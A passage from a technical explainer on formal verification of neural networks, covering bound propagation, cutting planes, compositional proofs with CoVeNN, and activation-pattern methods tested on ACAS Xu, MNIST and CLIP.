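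The same method works for any activation function that never decreases, because we can apply the function to the two bounds. Computing all the bounds takes about as much work as running the network twice.

For a single neuron, each of these steps is exact if the values before it can vary independently. They usually can't, because they all depend on the same inputs.

### What a box loses

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two identical hidden neurons, h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x). The output is y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5, and the specification requires y ≥ 0. The two neurons cancel, so y is always 0.5 and the specification holds.

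The box only restricts h₁ and h₂ to values between 0 and 1. It therefore allows h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, which gives y = −0.5, so the proof fails.

The reachable pairs (h₁, h₂) form a diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the smallest box around that line is the whole unit square. The reachable set lies inside the safe set, but every box that contains the reachable set also contains points outside the safe set, so computing the box more carefully wouldn't help. If we add the fact h₁ = h₂, the second half of the proof gives y = 0.5.

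Another remedy is to divide the input range. If we treat x ≤ 0.5 and x ≥ 0.5 separately, h₁ and h₂ can differ by at most 0.5 in each box, which is just enough to prove y ≥ 0. But the number of pieces grows as the specification gets tighter. With 0.05 in place of 0.5 in the formula for y, we would need 20 pieces, and dividing each of five inputs into 20 pieces would give 3.2 million boxes.

### Linear bounds

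A linear bound limits a neuron's value by an expression in the network's inputs rather than by a constant. *Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) stores a lower and an upper expression for each neuron. The lower expression for a weighted sum combines the lower expressions of neurons with positive weights and the upper expressions of neurons with negative weights. A ReLU that is always on leaves the expressions unchanged, and one that is always off replaces them with zero.

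An unstable ReLU requires an approximation. If its input s ranges from c to d, with c negative and d positive, its output never exceeds d(s − c)/(d − c), the straight line joining the two ends of its graph. Any line αs with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound.

In the example, both neurons are always on, so the lower and upper expressions for each are x. The x terms cancel, and the verifier obtains y = 0.5 exactly. Linear bounds can capture this cancellation because they express both neurons in terms of the same input.

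They lose part of it when the neurons become unstable. If x instead ranges from −1 to 1, the upper bound on h₂ is ½(x + 1) and the lower bound on h₁ is αx, so y is at least (α − ½)x. With α = ½, the lower bound on y is 0, better than the box's −0.5 but short of 0.5. With α = 0 or α = 1, it is −0.5, the same as the box's. Because the bounds depend so much on the slopes, α,β-CROWN adjusts its slopes by gradient ascent to improve them, as Ladner and colleagues describe.

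Linear bounds can even be looser than plain interval bounds. Yin and colleagues give the example of a network that computes s₁ = ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂), then s₂ = ReLU(s₁ + 1), and outputs −s₂. Both inputs range from 0 to 1, and the goal is to prove that the output is never positive. Their method uses 3x₁ − 2x₂ as the linear lower bound on s₁, which can be as low as −2 even though a ReLU never returns a negative number. The resulting upper bound on the output is 1, so the method has to split the problem to finish the proof. Interval bounds give s₁ ≥ 0, s₂ ≥ 1 and an output of at most −1, which proves the property without splitting. A verifier can avoid this problem by computing both kinds of bound and keeping the tighter one for each neuron.

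Dividing the input range may not make linear bounds tight enough either. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) considers a small network that, like Bollig's, outputs the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1. The task is to prove that the output is at most 1. After one input's range is halved ten times, the upper bound in the piece next to 1 is still about 1.001, and further halving never brings it down to 1. The paper's tool, DCut, divides the inputs along the line where the two are equal. The unstable neuron is then always active or always inactive in each part, so one split completes the proof. On the ACAS Xu networks, DCut needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than ReluVal, a tool that halves one input at a time.

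### Sets that keep more relations

Some verifiers use shapes, such as zonotopes, that describe several neurons jointly. In a zonotope, each value is a constant plus multiples of shared terms that lie between −1 and 1. When x lies between 0 and 1, we can write it as 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is a shared term. Both hidden neurons then equal 0.5 + 0.5e, and e cancels in the output. But at each unstable ReLU, the verifier adds a new term for the approximation error, so the errors of two neurons do not cancel.

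A star set also uses shared terms but can constrain them with linear inequalities. A verifier that splits into cases at every unstable neuron can represent the reachable set exactly as a collection of star sets, but each split may double the size of the collection.

These shapes are harder to use on large networks. A box for a layer of 10,000 neurons takes 20,000 numbers, while linear bounds on the same layer, written in terms of the 3,072 values in a small colour image, take about 61 million numbers. The tool nnenum, which uses zonotopes and star sets, does well on networks with few inputs but came eleventh of thirteen in the 2026 competition.

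Software formats have also favoured boxes. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for giving specifications to verifiers, could not express linear arithmetic constraints, according to Ladner and colleagues. Users therefore could not rely on every tool to accept an intermediate fact such as a − 0.4b ≥ 2, the interpolant from the previous section, as an input condition. Version 2.0, released in 2026, is more expressive.

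### The bounds inside a direct verifier

A direct verifier also computes bounds on hidden layers. It needs a range for every neuron to determine whether the neuron is unstable and, if so, which lines should bound its ReLU. Each range is a proved fact about the network's internals, so every modern direct proof already depends on thousands of such facts.

A decomposed proof discards more information than a direct one. When a direct verifier bounds a late layer, it can trace each expression back through all the earlier layers to the inputs, so terms shared between neurons can still cancel. In a decomposed proof, the verifier keeps only S, a summary of the state at the cut. Discarding the earlier weights, the linear expressions and any case splits frees memory, but the rest of the proof cannot use any relation between neurons that S omits.

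Direct verifiers also save computation. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clip-and-Verify* that existing tools usually compute the bounds on hidden layers once, at the start, and then improve only the bound on the output during branch and bound. Hidden neurons can outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude, so updating all their bounds in every subproblem would take too much computation. But a loose bound from the first pass weakens every later step, so researchers have looked for ways to tighten it or add the missing relations with little extra computation.

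### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is a linear inequality that holds for every real run of the network but excludes some impossible points in an over-approximation. In the example with x between −1 and 1, adding the cutting plane h₁ ≥ h₂ raises the lower bound on y from 0 to 0.5.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, a form of bound propagation that accepts any such inequality, including those that combine values from different layers, before or after the ReLU, with variables for whether neurons are on or off. GCP-CROWN gets its cutting planes from a mixed-integer programming solver, a general-purpose program for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. On large networks, the solver may run out of time before finding any.

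Zhou and colleagues avoid this solver by using the inequalities from finished branches of the search, such as z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1 (at least one of neurons 1 and 3 is on). In an ordinary search tree, that inequality adds nothing by itself, because every remaining branch already has neuron 1 or neuron 3 on. Their method therefore tries to shorten it by dropping the condition on neuron 1 and checking whether "neuron 3 off" alone is enough for the proof. If so, any counterexample must have neuron 3 on, and the verifier can use this fact in the branch where neuron 1 is on.

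On one CIFAR-10 image classifier, the verifier proved robustness for 47.5% of images without cutting planes, 49% with the solver's cutting planes, and 54.5% with the new method. At most 65% could be proved robust, because the rest are known failures. On the larger CIFAR-100 networks, the verifier completed 119 proofs both without cutting planes and with the solver's, and 125 with the new method.

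### Tightening bounds backwards from the output

A verifier normally computes bounds from the input forwards, but it can also use the output condition. Because it is looking for a counterexample, it can assume that the output violates B and work out what this implies about the hidden values. In the worked example from the previous section, a violation requires a ≤ 0.4b. Since b is at most 1, a would have to be at most 0.4. The forward bounds put a between 2 and 4, so no violation exists.

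*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) turns this idea into an algorithm called INVPROP. Suppose we want a lower bound on a hidden value z, and let f(x) be the verifier's objective, which is negative for a counterexample. For any γ ≥ 0, z + γf(x) is at most z whenever f(x) ≤ 0, so its minimum over the whole input region is a lower bound on z for every counterexample. Setting γ to zero gives the ordinary bound, and INVPROP uses gradient ascent to search for a γ that gives a tighter one.

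INVPROP starts with ordinary forward bounds, then works from the last layer back to the input, tightening each neuron's lower and upper bounds. A better bound in one layer can improve the bounds in layers before and after it, so the algorithm repeats the process until the bounds stop improving. The amount of computation grows with the square of the network's depth, rather than in proportion to depth as in ordinary bound propagation.

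On 200 robustness problems for handwritten digits, α,β-CROWN proved 149 alone and 154 with INVPROP added. An earlier method, DeepSRGR, used the same information but relied on a linear programming solver. It proved 133, and its average time per problem ranged from 13 minutes to two and a half hours across the four networks, compared with less than nine seconds for INVPROP.

Kotha and colleagues also tested an object detector with 167,000 neurons. They set aside the problems that α,β-CROWN could prove immediately, which left 116. α,β-CROWN proved 48 of these, and adding INVPROP on the last two hidden layers raised the total to 54.

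These gains are modest because the input region in a robustness problem is already small. INVPROP helps much more when the input condition barely restricts the inputs. In one control problem, the task was to enclose all the starting states from which a system would hit an obstacle ten steps later. INVPROP's enclosure was about 1.5 times the volume of the true set, compared with about 4,000 times for the best available earlier method.

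Bounds obtained this way apply only to possible counterexamples, not to every input in A, so they can't serve as S in the composition rule. INVPROP also needs the layers after a neuron to tighten that neuron's bounds, so a verifier with only the first half of a network can't run it.

Clip-and-Verify reduces the computation needed to update hidden bounds during the search. Each split adds an inequality on the inputs, which the verifier can use to shrink the input box. Suppose two inputs lie between 0 and 1 and a split adds x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5. Then neither input can exceed 0.5, so the upper bound on a neuron that computes x₁ + 2x₂ falls from 3 to 1.5 without a new pass through the network. A slower version of the method uses the inequality directly and finds the exact maximum, 1.

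For one network with about 6,200 hidden neurons, recomputing all the bounds took 10 seconds per subproblem, while updating them from a smaller input box took 0.3 seconds. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues report that clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96% on some benchmarks.

### How CoVeNN divides a network

All these methods keep the whole network in view. Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, instead aim to verify networks that are too large for a direct verifier's memory. Their program, CoVeNN, divides a network into consecutive pieces, uses a box as the intermediate fact at each cut, and calls an existing verifier on one piece at a time. It works as follows:

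1. **Choose the cuts.** CoVeNN prefers cuts that fall between layers, involve few values and come late in the network. It also makes each piece as large as the verifier can handle, to keep the number of pieces small.
2. **Compute coarse bounds.** The verifier bounds the outputs of the first piece, and this box becomes the input condition for the second piece, and so on. If the bounds on the last piece already satisfy B, the proof is complete.
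3. **Sample.** Otherwise, CoVeNN searches for inputs to a piece that make each of its outputs as small or as large as possible. The results form a sampled box, which is usually too small to contain every reachable value.
4. **Interpolate.** CoVeNN proposes new bounds between the sampled box and the coarse one. A factor F sets how far out they lie, from the sampled box at F = 0 to the coarse box at F = 1. It does this only for the neurons with the widest ranges, 128 of them in the best configuration.
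5. **Verify and loosen.** The verifier tries to prove each proposed bound. If a bound fails, CoVeNN loosens it by the amount of the shortfall.
6. **Try the last piece again.** The verifier now uses the tighter box as the input condition. If the proof still fails, CoVeNN starts another round, up to a limit of four rounds or one hour.

Step 5 works because a failed attempt to prove a bound still proves a weaker one. Suppose the proposed bound is Y ≥ 3, and the verifier can only prove that Y − 3 ≥ −0.4. Then Y ≥ 2.6, so CoVeNN keeps 2.6 as the new bound. CoVeNN uses the samples only to choose which bounds to try, not to prove them.

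Duong and colleagues give an example with two neurons at the cut. The coarse bounds are ±5 and ±10, and the sampled values reach ±2 and ±4. With a factor of 0.5, the proposed bounds should be ±3.5 and ±7, but the submitted paper and the conference slides give ±3 and ±5, which no single factor produces. The verifier can prove ±4 and ±7, so the first proposed bound is too tight by 0.5 and the second holds. The back half of the proof fails with the coarse bounds but succeeds with the proven ones.

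### What CoVeNN proved

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks, with 20 robustness specifications for each. Four are residual image classifiers with 6 to 36 blocks of layers. The other three are variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a small set of numbers and reconstruct it. The specifications for the autoencoders require the reconstruction to stay close to the original image when the input changes slightly. All runs used a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

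The table gives the number of proofs out of 20 for each network. "Coarse only" means CoVeNN with NeuralSAT, stopped after step 2.

| Network | Layers | Neurons | Pieces | NeuralSAT alone | Coarse only | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | α,β-CROWN alone | CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE_BASE | 20 | 43,000 | 1–2 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| VAE_WIDE | 20 | 86,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
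| VAE_DEEP | 28 | 44,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| RESNET6 | 20 | 283,000 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| RESNET12 | 38 | 627,000 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| RESNET18 | 56 | 700,000 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| RESNET36 | 110 | 1,032,000 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Total | | | | 14 | 45 | 95 | 11 | 59 |

Using NeuralSAT as its verifier, CoVeNN proved 95 of the 140 specifications, nearly seven times as many as NeuralSAT alone. The improvement comes mainly from fitting the problem into memory. RESNET6 fits in memory without being divided, and on that network CoVeNN proved exactly as many specifications as the verifier it used. In a separate test on residual networks of increasing depth, CoVeNN and the two direct verifiers proved almost the same number of specifications on networks of up to nine blocks. From 12 blocks on, both direct verifiers ran out of memory on every problem, while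 CoVeNN still proved between six and eight out of ten.

On RESNET12 and RESNET36, every proof came from the coarse bounds alone. The direct verifiers evidently failed on these problems because they lacked memory, not because the proofs were intricate. A direct verifier might have proved them too if it had used less memory or run on a card with more. Duong and colleagues tried running the direct verifiers on a CPU with 128 gigabytes of memory, but the operating system stopped some runs, and in others a single bounding pass took more than half an hour.

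Refinement, in steps 3 to 6, added the other 50 proofs, most of them on the autoencoders. On VAE_BASE, it narrowed the ranges of about 91% of the neurons at the cuts by about 31%. On RESNET18, narrowing the ranges of only 6% of the neurons by about 5% was enough to double the number of proofs from 9 to 18. On VAE_DEEP, 15 of the 20 runs were still refining when they reached the time limit.

Refining more neurons in each round tightens more bounds but takes longer. With 64 neurons, CoVeNN proved only 83 specifications because it tightened too few bounds. With 256, it proved 91 or 92, and didn't prove more because checking so many bounds often used up the hour. The factor F made little difference.

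The results also depend on the underlying verifier. α,β-CROWN did poorly on the autoencoders, partly because several of its heuristics don't support the layers that enlarge the image during reconstruction. Duong and colleagues also didn't tune its many settings as its developers would have.

CoVeNN's proofs are only as sound as the verifier that supplies the bounds, because one false bound at a cut invalidates every later step. This is a concern with NeuralSAT, which gave many faulty answers in the 2026 competition. The results with α,β-CROWN provide some independent support for the residual networks, since the published counts imply that CoVeNN also proved 49 of its 51 NeuralSAT-based specifications with that verifier. For the autoencoders, it proved at most 9 of the 44 with both verifiers.

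CoVeNN can return only "proved" or "unknown". When the last piece fails, the verifier may find values at the cut that lead to a violation, but CoVeNN doesn't check whether any real input produces them, and it doesn't use them to decide which bounds to tighten. The 42 specifications that no tool settled may therefore be true or false.

Using boxes at the cuts also limits what CoVeNN can prove. If it cut the two-neuron example after the hidden layer, no amount of refinement would prove y ≥ 0, because every valid box there includes the point (0, 1). Preferring cuts with few values reduces this risk. An autoencoder can be cut at the compressed image, which is only a small set of numbers, but many other networks have no comparable bottleneck. Adding a few relations between neurons to the box might help, but the publication list of Duong (2026), last updated in February, includes no follow-up to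 CoVeNN.

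## Patterns of active and inactive neurons

A box gives bounds on each neuron's value, while an activation pattern records only whether the neuron is on or off. The pattern omits most of the information in a box but is enough for the verifier to avoid a case split.

Gopinath and colleagues, whose small network served as the worked example earlier, define a pattern as an assignment of "on" or "off" to some of a network's neurons. The other neurons can be in either state. A pattern is also a condition on inputs. An input x satisfies the pattern σ if

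N(x) > 0 for every neuron N that σ lists as on, and N(x) = 0 for every neuron N that σ lists as off,

where N(x) is the neuron's value when the network runs on x. The pattern's support is the share of inputs that satisfy it. In practice, researchers estimate the support by counting examples in a dataset.

In the worked example, the first hidden layer computes a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The pattern "a on, b off" means that x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Since b is zero, the second-layer neurons c and d receive 0.5a and −0.5a, so c is on and d is off. The outputs are then y₁ = c and y₂ = −c, so y₁ > y₂ for every input that satisfies the pattern.

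### Fixing every neuron up to a layer

Suppose a pattern fixes the state of every neuron from the first layer up to some later one. Gopinath and colleagues prove that the inputs satisfying it form a convex region, which means that the straight line between any two points of the region stays inside it. The proof goes through the network layer by layer:

1. A neuron in the first layer computes ReLU(w·x + b). Fixing its state puts one linear inequality on the input: w·x + b > 0 if the neuron is on, and w·x + b ≤ 0 if it is off.
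2. For inputs that satisfy these inequalities, each first-layer neuron equals either w·x + b or zero. The whole layer is therefore a linear function of x.
3. A neuron in the second layer takes a weighted sum of these values and applies a ReLU. A weighted sum of linear functions is linear, so fixing this neuron's state adds one more linear inequality on x.
4. The same argument works for every later layer that the pattern fixes.

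The pattern is therefore equivalent to one linear inequality per neuron. Each inequality holds on one side of a flat boundary, so the points that satisfy all of them form a convex set.

If the pattern fixes every neuron in the network, the output is also a linear function of x on this region. If B is a convex condition, such as "this class has the highest score", any input with an acceptable output gives a proved region with almost no extra work. The proved region consists of the inputs that share the full pattern and for which the linear function satisfies B.

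### Fixing one layer only

A pattern can also fix the states of neurons in one later layer and leave all earlier neurons free. To find the inputs that satisfy it, we can go through every combination of states for the earlier neurons. Each combination, together with the pattern, describes a convex region, which may be empty. The inputs that satisfy the pattern are the union of these regions.

The union need not be convex. For example, suppose a network has a single input x and its first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). A second-layer neuron adds the two values, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. It is on when x is above 1 or below −1, so the pattern "this neuron is on" holds on two separate intervals.

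In an ACAS Xu network, 200 neurons come before the fifth hidden layer, so a pattern on that layer could combine up to 2²⁰⁰ regions, or about 10⁶⁰. Most of these regions are empty, but the rest are still too many to list.

A proof that fails when the pattern fixes the earlier neurons can succeed when it leaves them free. When we tried "a on, b off" as the intermediate fact for the worked example, it failed because some inputs in A turn b on. The second-layer pattern "c on, d off" works even though b changes state within A. The interval bounds already showed that c is on and d is off throughout A, and y₁ > y₂ follows immediately.

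A pattern doesn't specify how large the activations are, though. The box in the earlier proof guaranteed that y₁ exceeds y₂ by at least 1.6, but this pattern guarantees only that y₁ is larger. Patterns are therefore better suited to specifications about which class or advisory the network outputs than to those that require a particular margin.

### Easy proofs against wide coverage

Fixing more neurons makes a pattern easier to reason about but reduces the number of inputs it covers. Gopinath and colleagues measured this on a digit classifier with ten layers of ten neurons, using MNIST's 60,000 training images. One pattern that fixes all 100 neurons covers a single image. Another, which fixes the first layer and one neuron in the second, covers 3,904 images, all of which the network classifies as a 6.

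The contrast is larger on ACAS Xu, where they had 384,221 recorded inputs for one of the 45 networks. A pattern on the fifth hidden layer, associated with the advisory "clear of conflict", covers 109,417 of them. They also split this pattern into convex pieces by adding the states of earlier neurons observed on recorded inputs. They proved 3,600 of these pieces at an average of one minute each, or 60 hours in total, but the proved pieces cover only 5,532 recorded inputs. Proving a strengthened version of the original layer pattern took less than five minutes.

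The convex pieces can be very thin. Inside one, Gopinath and colleagues found a box where the distance to the intruder ranges from 39,688 to 60,760 feet, but the angle to it ranges only from 1.57 to 1.59 radians and the relative heading is fixed at −3.14.

The composition rule requires every input in A to satisfy S. If S fixes the state of every neuron up to some layer, then A ⇒ S is true only when none of those neurons changes state anywhere in A. The network up to that layer is then linear on A and would be easy for a direct verifier to handle. A pattern on one layer requires only the neurons it lists to be stable, so it is more likely to cover a large A.

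With fewer neurons in the pattern, A ⇒ S is more likely to be true, but S ⇒ B is less likely to be true and involves more case splits. The two methods that Gopinath and colleagues use to find patterns handle this tradeoff differently.

### Relaxing the pattern of one input

The first method starts with a pattern that is too narrow and removes as much of it as possible:

1. Run the network on an input whose output satisfies B, and record the state of every neuron.
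2. Ask a solver whether this full pattern implies B. If it doesn't, add B's condition on the output to the pattern and stop.
3. Drop the last hidden layer from the pattern and ask again. Continue towards the input, one layer at a time, until the proof fails.
4. Put back the layer whose removal made the proof fail.
5. Try dropping each neuron in that layer, one at a time, and put it back if the proof fails without it.

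In the small network, the input (1, −1) gives the full pattern "a on, b off, c on, d off". The proof still holds without the conditions on c and d, because the states of a and b determine theirs. It fails without the condition on a, because an input that turns off both a and b gives two equal outputs. It also fails without the condition on b, because the input (2, 1) turns a on but gives two outputs of zero. The method therefore returns "a on, b off".

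The result is minimal in the sense that removing any one neuron from the last remaining layer breaks the proof. A different pattern might cover more inputs, but finding the best one could require checking exponentially many candidates. This method makes at most one solver call per layer plus one per neuron in the widest layer, or 56 calls for an ACAS Xu network. The early calls are easy because the pattern fixes nearly every ReLU as active or inactive. Later calls take longer because the solver may have to split cases on the ReLUs in each dropped layer.

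The method always keeps every layer before the last one in the pattern, so it produces convex regions, which therefore have narrow coverage. On the digit classifier, nine of the 22 patterns it found covered ten training images or fewer.

### Learning patterns from recorded states

In the second method, Gopinath and colleagues use data to guess patterns on a single layer before calling the solver. They run the network on many inputs and record, for each input, the states of the neurons in that layer and whether the output satisfies B. They illustrate this with five inputs to the small network.

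| Input (x₁, x₂) | a | b | y₁ > y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

A standard algorithm then learns a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that predicts the last column from the neuron states. Here the questions are whether a is on and whether b is on. Each path through the tree is a pattern. The path "a on, b off" leads only to inputs with y₁ > y₂, so it becomes a candidate rule. The path "a on, b on" leads to one input with y₁ > y₂ and one without, so the method discards it.

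The algorithm tends to find short paths that separate the data well, so the patterns usually have few neurons and high support. But a rule that holds for every recorded input can still fail on others, so the solver has to check it. The method tests the rules with the highest support first.

If the solver finds a counterexample, the method strengthens the pattern by adding every other neuron in the layer that has the same state for all recorded inputs satisfying the pattern. The stronger pattern still covers all of those inputs, but it may exclude unrecorded ones. If the proof fails again, the method fixes the entire layer to the states from one recorded input. If that fails too, it discards the pattern.

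An alternative is to add the counterexample to the data and learn a new tree. Gopinath and colleagues point out that this could take too many solver calls, because each new tree may lead to another counterexample.

### The ACAS Xu experiment

Gopinath and colleagues tested whether learned patterns could speed up real proofs. They chose three specifications, each requiring the network to advise "clear of conflict" throughout some region of inputs, and used Reluplex as the solver. Learning patterns took 45 seconds per layer, or four and a half minutes in total. For each specification, they chose the pattern that covered the most recorded inputs in A. This was the same pattern for all three, on the fifth of the six hidden layers.

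| Specification | Recorded inputs in A that fit the pattern | Direct proof | Divided proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | 195 of 195 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Property 2 | 5,276 of 7,618 | none within 12 hours | longest job 2 h 10 min |
| Property 3 | 256 of 441 | about 5 hours | longest job 1 h 30 min |

Only Property 1 uses the composition rule as intended. The original pattern was not enough to guarantee the advisory, so it was strengthened until it fixed the states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. Reluplex then proved S ⇒ B in five minutes and A ⇒ S in two. Including the time to learn the patterns, the total is eleven and a half minutes, less than half the time of the direct proof. It isn't clear whether the five minutes include the failed checks of weaker patterns.

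The proof of A ⇒ S shows that 48 of the 50 neurons in the fifth layer never change state in A, even though A contains a wide range of distances and speeds. On A, the back half of the network was therefore close to linear before the last hidden layer. Modern direct verifiers look for such stable neurons when they compute their first bounds, so they may get part of the same benefit without being given a pattern.

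Properties 2 and 3 cover much larger regions. Property 2, for example, allows almost any speed for either aircraft. Since A ⇒ S was false for both, Gopinath and colleagues divided A into smaller regions as follows:

1. For each recorded input that did fit the pattern, they took the states of all neurons up to the fifth layer. Each set of states defines a convex region.
2. They had Reluplex check that the network satisfies B on the part of A inside each region, with the checks running in parallel. This took an hour for Property 2 and six minutes for Property 3.
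3. They used a linear program to find a large box inside each region.
4. They divided the part of A outside these boxes into pieces and checked all the pieces in parallel.

Step 3 uses boxes because the space around them can be divided into more boxes. The convex regions have slanted sides, so the space between them would be awkward to describe. Using boxes means that step 4 checks some inputs a second time.

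Each check in steps 2 and 4 covers the whole network, from input to output, for a small part of A. The activation patterns help in choosing where to divide the input region, but the proof never uses an intermediate fact as a step. Properties 2 and 3 are therefore evidence for dividing the inputs into cases, and provide little evidence about the composition rule.

The table also understates the computation needed for the divided proofs of these two properties, because it gives the time of only the longest job, whereas the direct proof was a single job. Gopinath and colleagues do not report the number of jobs or their total running time. Their server had eight cores, and eight jobs of an hour and a half would add up to 12 hours of computation, more than twice what Property 3 took directly. If there were more jobs than cores, the wait was also longer than the longest job. The gain is more convincing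 for Property 2, since the direct attempt produced no result in 12 hours.

All three specifications also require the advisory whose patterns cover by far the most recorded inputs. For the four turning advisories, no pattern in any layer covered more than 2,138 recorded inputs, partly because those advisories are rarer in the data. The patterns available for proving a specification such as "turn right when an intruder is close on the left" would therefore have covered far fewer inputs.

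### The same property with current verifiers

Property 2 appears to be the sixth of the ten standard ACAS Xu specifications. MathWorks' MATLAB tutorial *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* applies that specification to the same network and describes it as requiring "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. The tutorial's proof uses α,β-CROWN, which splits the input region directly and needs no learned patterns.

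Verifiers now settle this problem quickly, according to the detailed results that Kaulen and colleagues published for the 2025 competition. Judging by the order of the benchmark, nnenum completed the proof in 4.7 seconds, NeuralSAT in 20, CORA in 23 and PyRAT in 64. For some tools, much of this is start-up time. NeuralSAT took about 18 seconds on even the easiest ACAS Xu proofs.

nnenum's direct proof took less than a nine-thousandth of the 12 hours that Reluplex had without finishing. It was also about 1,600 times faster than the longest job in the divided proof. Some of this comes from hardware, since nnenum ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors, but eight times as many processors cannot account for a difference of this size. Most of it must come from better algorithms.

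On networks this small, learning the patterns now takes far longer than proving the specification directly. The experiment on Property 1 still shows that dividing a proof with a pattern can save a solver time. We can't tell from it whether this would still save time if a current verifier were used both with and without the pattern, or on a network that is hard for current verifiers.

### What Prophecy proves

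*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turns the decision-tree method into a usable tool. It can learn rules with thresholds, such as "neuron 5 is above 2,202.6", as well as on/off patterns, and it checks them with Marabou, a newer solver than Reluplex.

A rule learned from data can apply to inputs that look nothing like the data, and Prophecy doesn't try to prove it for all of them. It proceeds as follows:

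1. Choose the rule for a class that has the most support in the training data, and collect the training inputs that satisfy it.
2. Draw the smallest box that contains all these inputs, and a second box around their values at the rule's layer.
3. For each rival class, ask Marabou whether any input lies in the first box, produces layer values in the second, and gets a higher score for the rival than for the chosen class.
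4. If Marabou rules out every rival, the proof is complete. Otherwise, restrict the layer values to those of one training input and try the remaining rivals again.
5. If this also fails, restrict the input itself to that one training example.

The procedure always ends with a proof, because step 5 only requires confirming what the network does on a single known input. A report that Prophecy has "proved" a rule therefore means little unless we know which step the proof succeeded at.

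Even a proof in the first round covers only inputs inside both boxes. The boxes contain all the supporting training inputs, but a new input can satisfy the rule and fall outside them. To use such a result in the composition rule, we would have to define S as the set of inputs inside both boxes and separately prove that every input in A is in S.

The paper reports two proofs for an MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, of 32 and 10 neurons. The first proof concerns a rule for the digit 5, which Marabou proved in 15 seconds during the first round. The rule consists of thresholds on the 10-neuron layer, and 4,332 training images support it.

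This proof is less impressive than it sounds, because the rule it relies on already implies most of the result. The layer has one neuron for each digit and appears to be the network's output. The rule requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6 and puts upper limits on the other nine. For eight of them, the limit is lower than 2,202.6, so the rule already implies that 5 beats those eight digits. The proof only has to show that 5 also beats 9, whose limit is 2,664.

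The second rule, for the digit 2, is an on/off pattern on the 32-neuron layer, with 917 supporting images. Marabou proved that the network never ranks any of the digits 4 to 9 above 2 within the rule's boxes. It ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3, so the guarantee is partial, and an image inside the boxes might still get one of those three labels. The attempt took 20 minutes.

The timeouts are a little surprising, because little of the network comes after this layer. If the box around the layer's values were enough to rule out a rival, Marabou would need only the last layer to do so. For the three remaining digits, the box probably contains values that favour the rival. Marabou would then have to determine whether any image in the input box produces those values, which means analysing the convolutional layers as well.

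Learning rules requires much less computation than proving them, so Prophecy can also run on models far too large for Marabou. Gopinath and colleagues applied it to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to find rules that predict when CLIP labels a picture of a car or truck correctly. Prophecy took 81 seconds to learn rules from 263,168 neuron values per image, but the researchers did not try to prove the rules.

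The rules did not generalise either. On new images, the main rule for correct answers was right 67% of the time, but the published figures imply that CLIP was correct on 67% of those images overall. With only about 350 training images and hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from, a decision tree can easily find thresholds that fit the training data by chance. A solver could disprove such a rule by finding a counterexample, but no current solver can handle a network as large as CLIP.

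## Guarantees that depend on the network's internal state

The composition rule requires a proof of A ⇒ S, so the input condition A must be written in a form that a verifier can read. For ACAS Xu, A is easy to write, because "an intruder is close and approaching from the left" translates into ranges for five numbers. For a network that steers a car from camera images, a natural requirement is that it never steers sharply left when the road bends right, but nobody knows how to write "the road bends right" as constraints on a million pixels.

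The other premise, S ⇒ B, doesn't mention the input condition, so a verifier can still try to prove it. If it succeeds, we have a conditional guarantee that the network's output satisfies B whenever its hidden values satisfy S.

### What half a proof guarantees

When S concerns a single late layer, the verifier only has to analyse the layers after it, which may be a small part of a network with millions of neurons. The guarantee can also cover inputs unlike any known example. Anyone can check whether it applies to an input by running the network and comparing the hidden values with S.

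However, a proof that S implies B doesn't connect S to anything outside the network. Suppose S usually holds for photographs of dogs, and B requires the label "dog". If a photograph of a cat happens to satisfy S, the proof guarantees that the network will label it "dog". If a photograph of a dog violates S, perhaps because of an unusual angle, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Researchers estimate how often each of these happens by counting examples in a test set. The overall claim therefore combines a proof of what the network does when S holds with a statistical estimate of how well S matches the inputs we care about.

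### Activation patterns as specifications

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) use activation patterns in this way in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*. They argue that the usual robustness specification is too narrow because it covers only small changes to one known image. In the 2021 VNN-COMP benchmarks, the largest change allowed to an MNIST image was 0.05 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any two images of the same digit differ by much more than that in at least one pixel. So even if a verifier proved robustness around every training image, the proofs would cover 0% of the test images.

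Larger neighbourhoods don't solve the problem, because they soon contain real counterexamples. Changing the pixels of one training image of a 1 by at most 0.2 can make the network classify it as an 8, and its nearest test image is much further away than 0.2.

Instead, Geng and colleagues look for one pattern per class. They find it by counting, which is simpler than the decision trees of the previous section:

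1. Run the network on every training image of the class.
2. For each neuron, compute the share of these images for which it is on.
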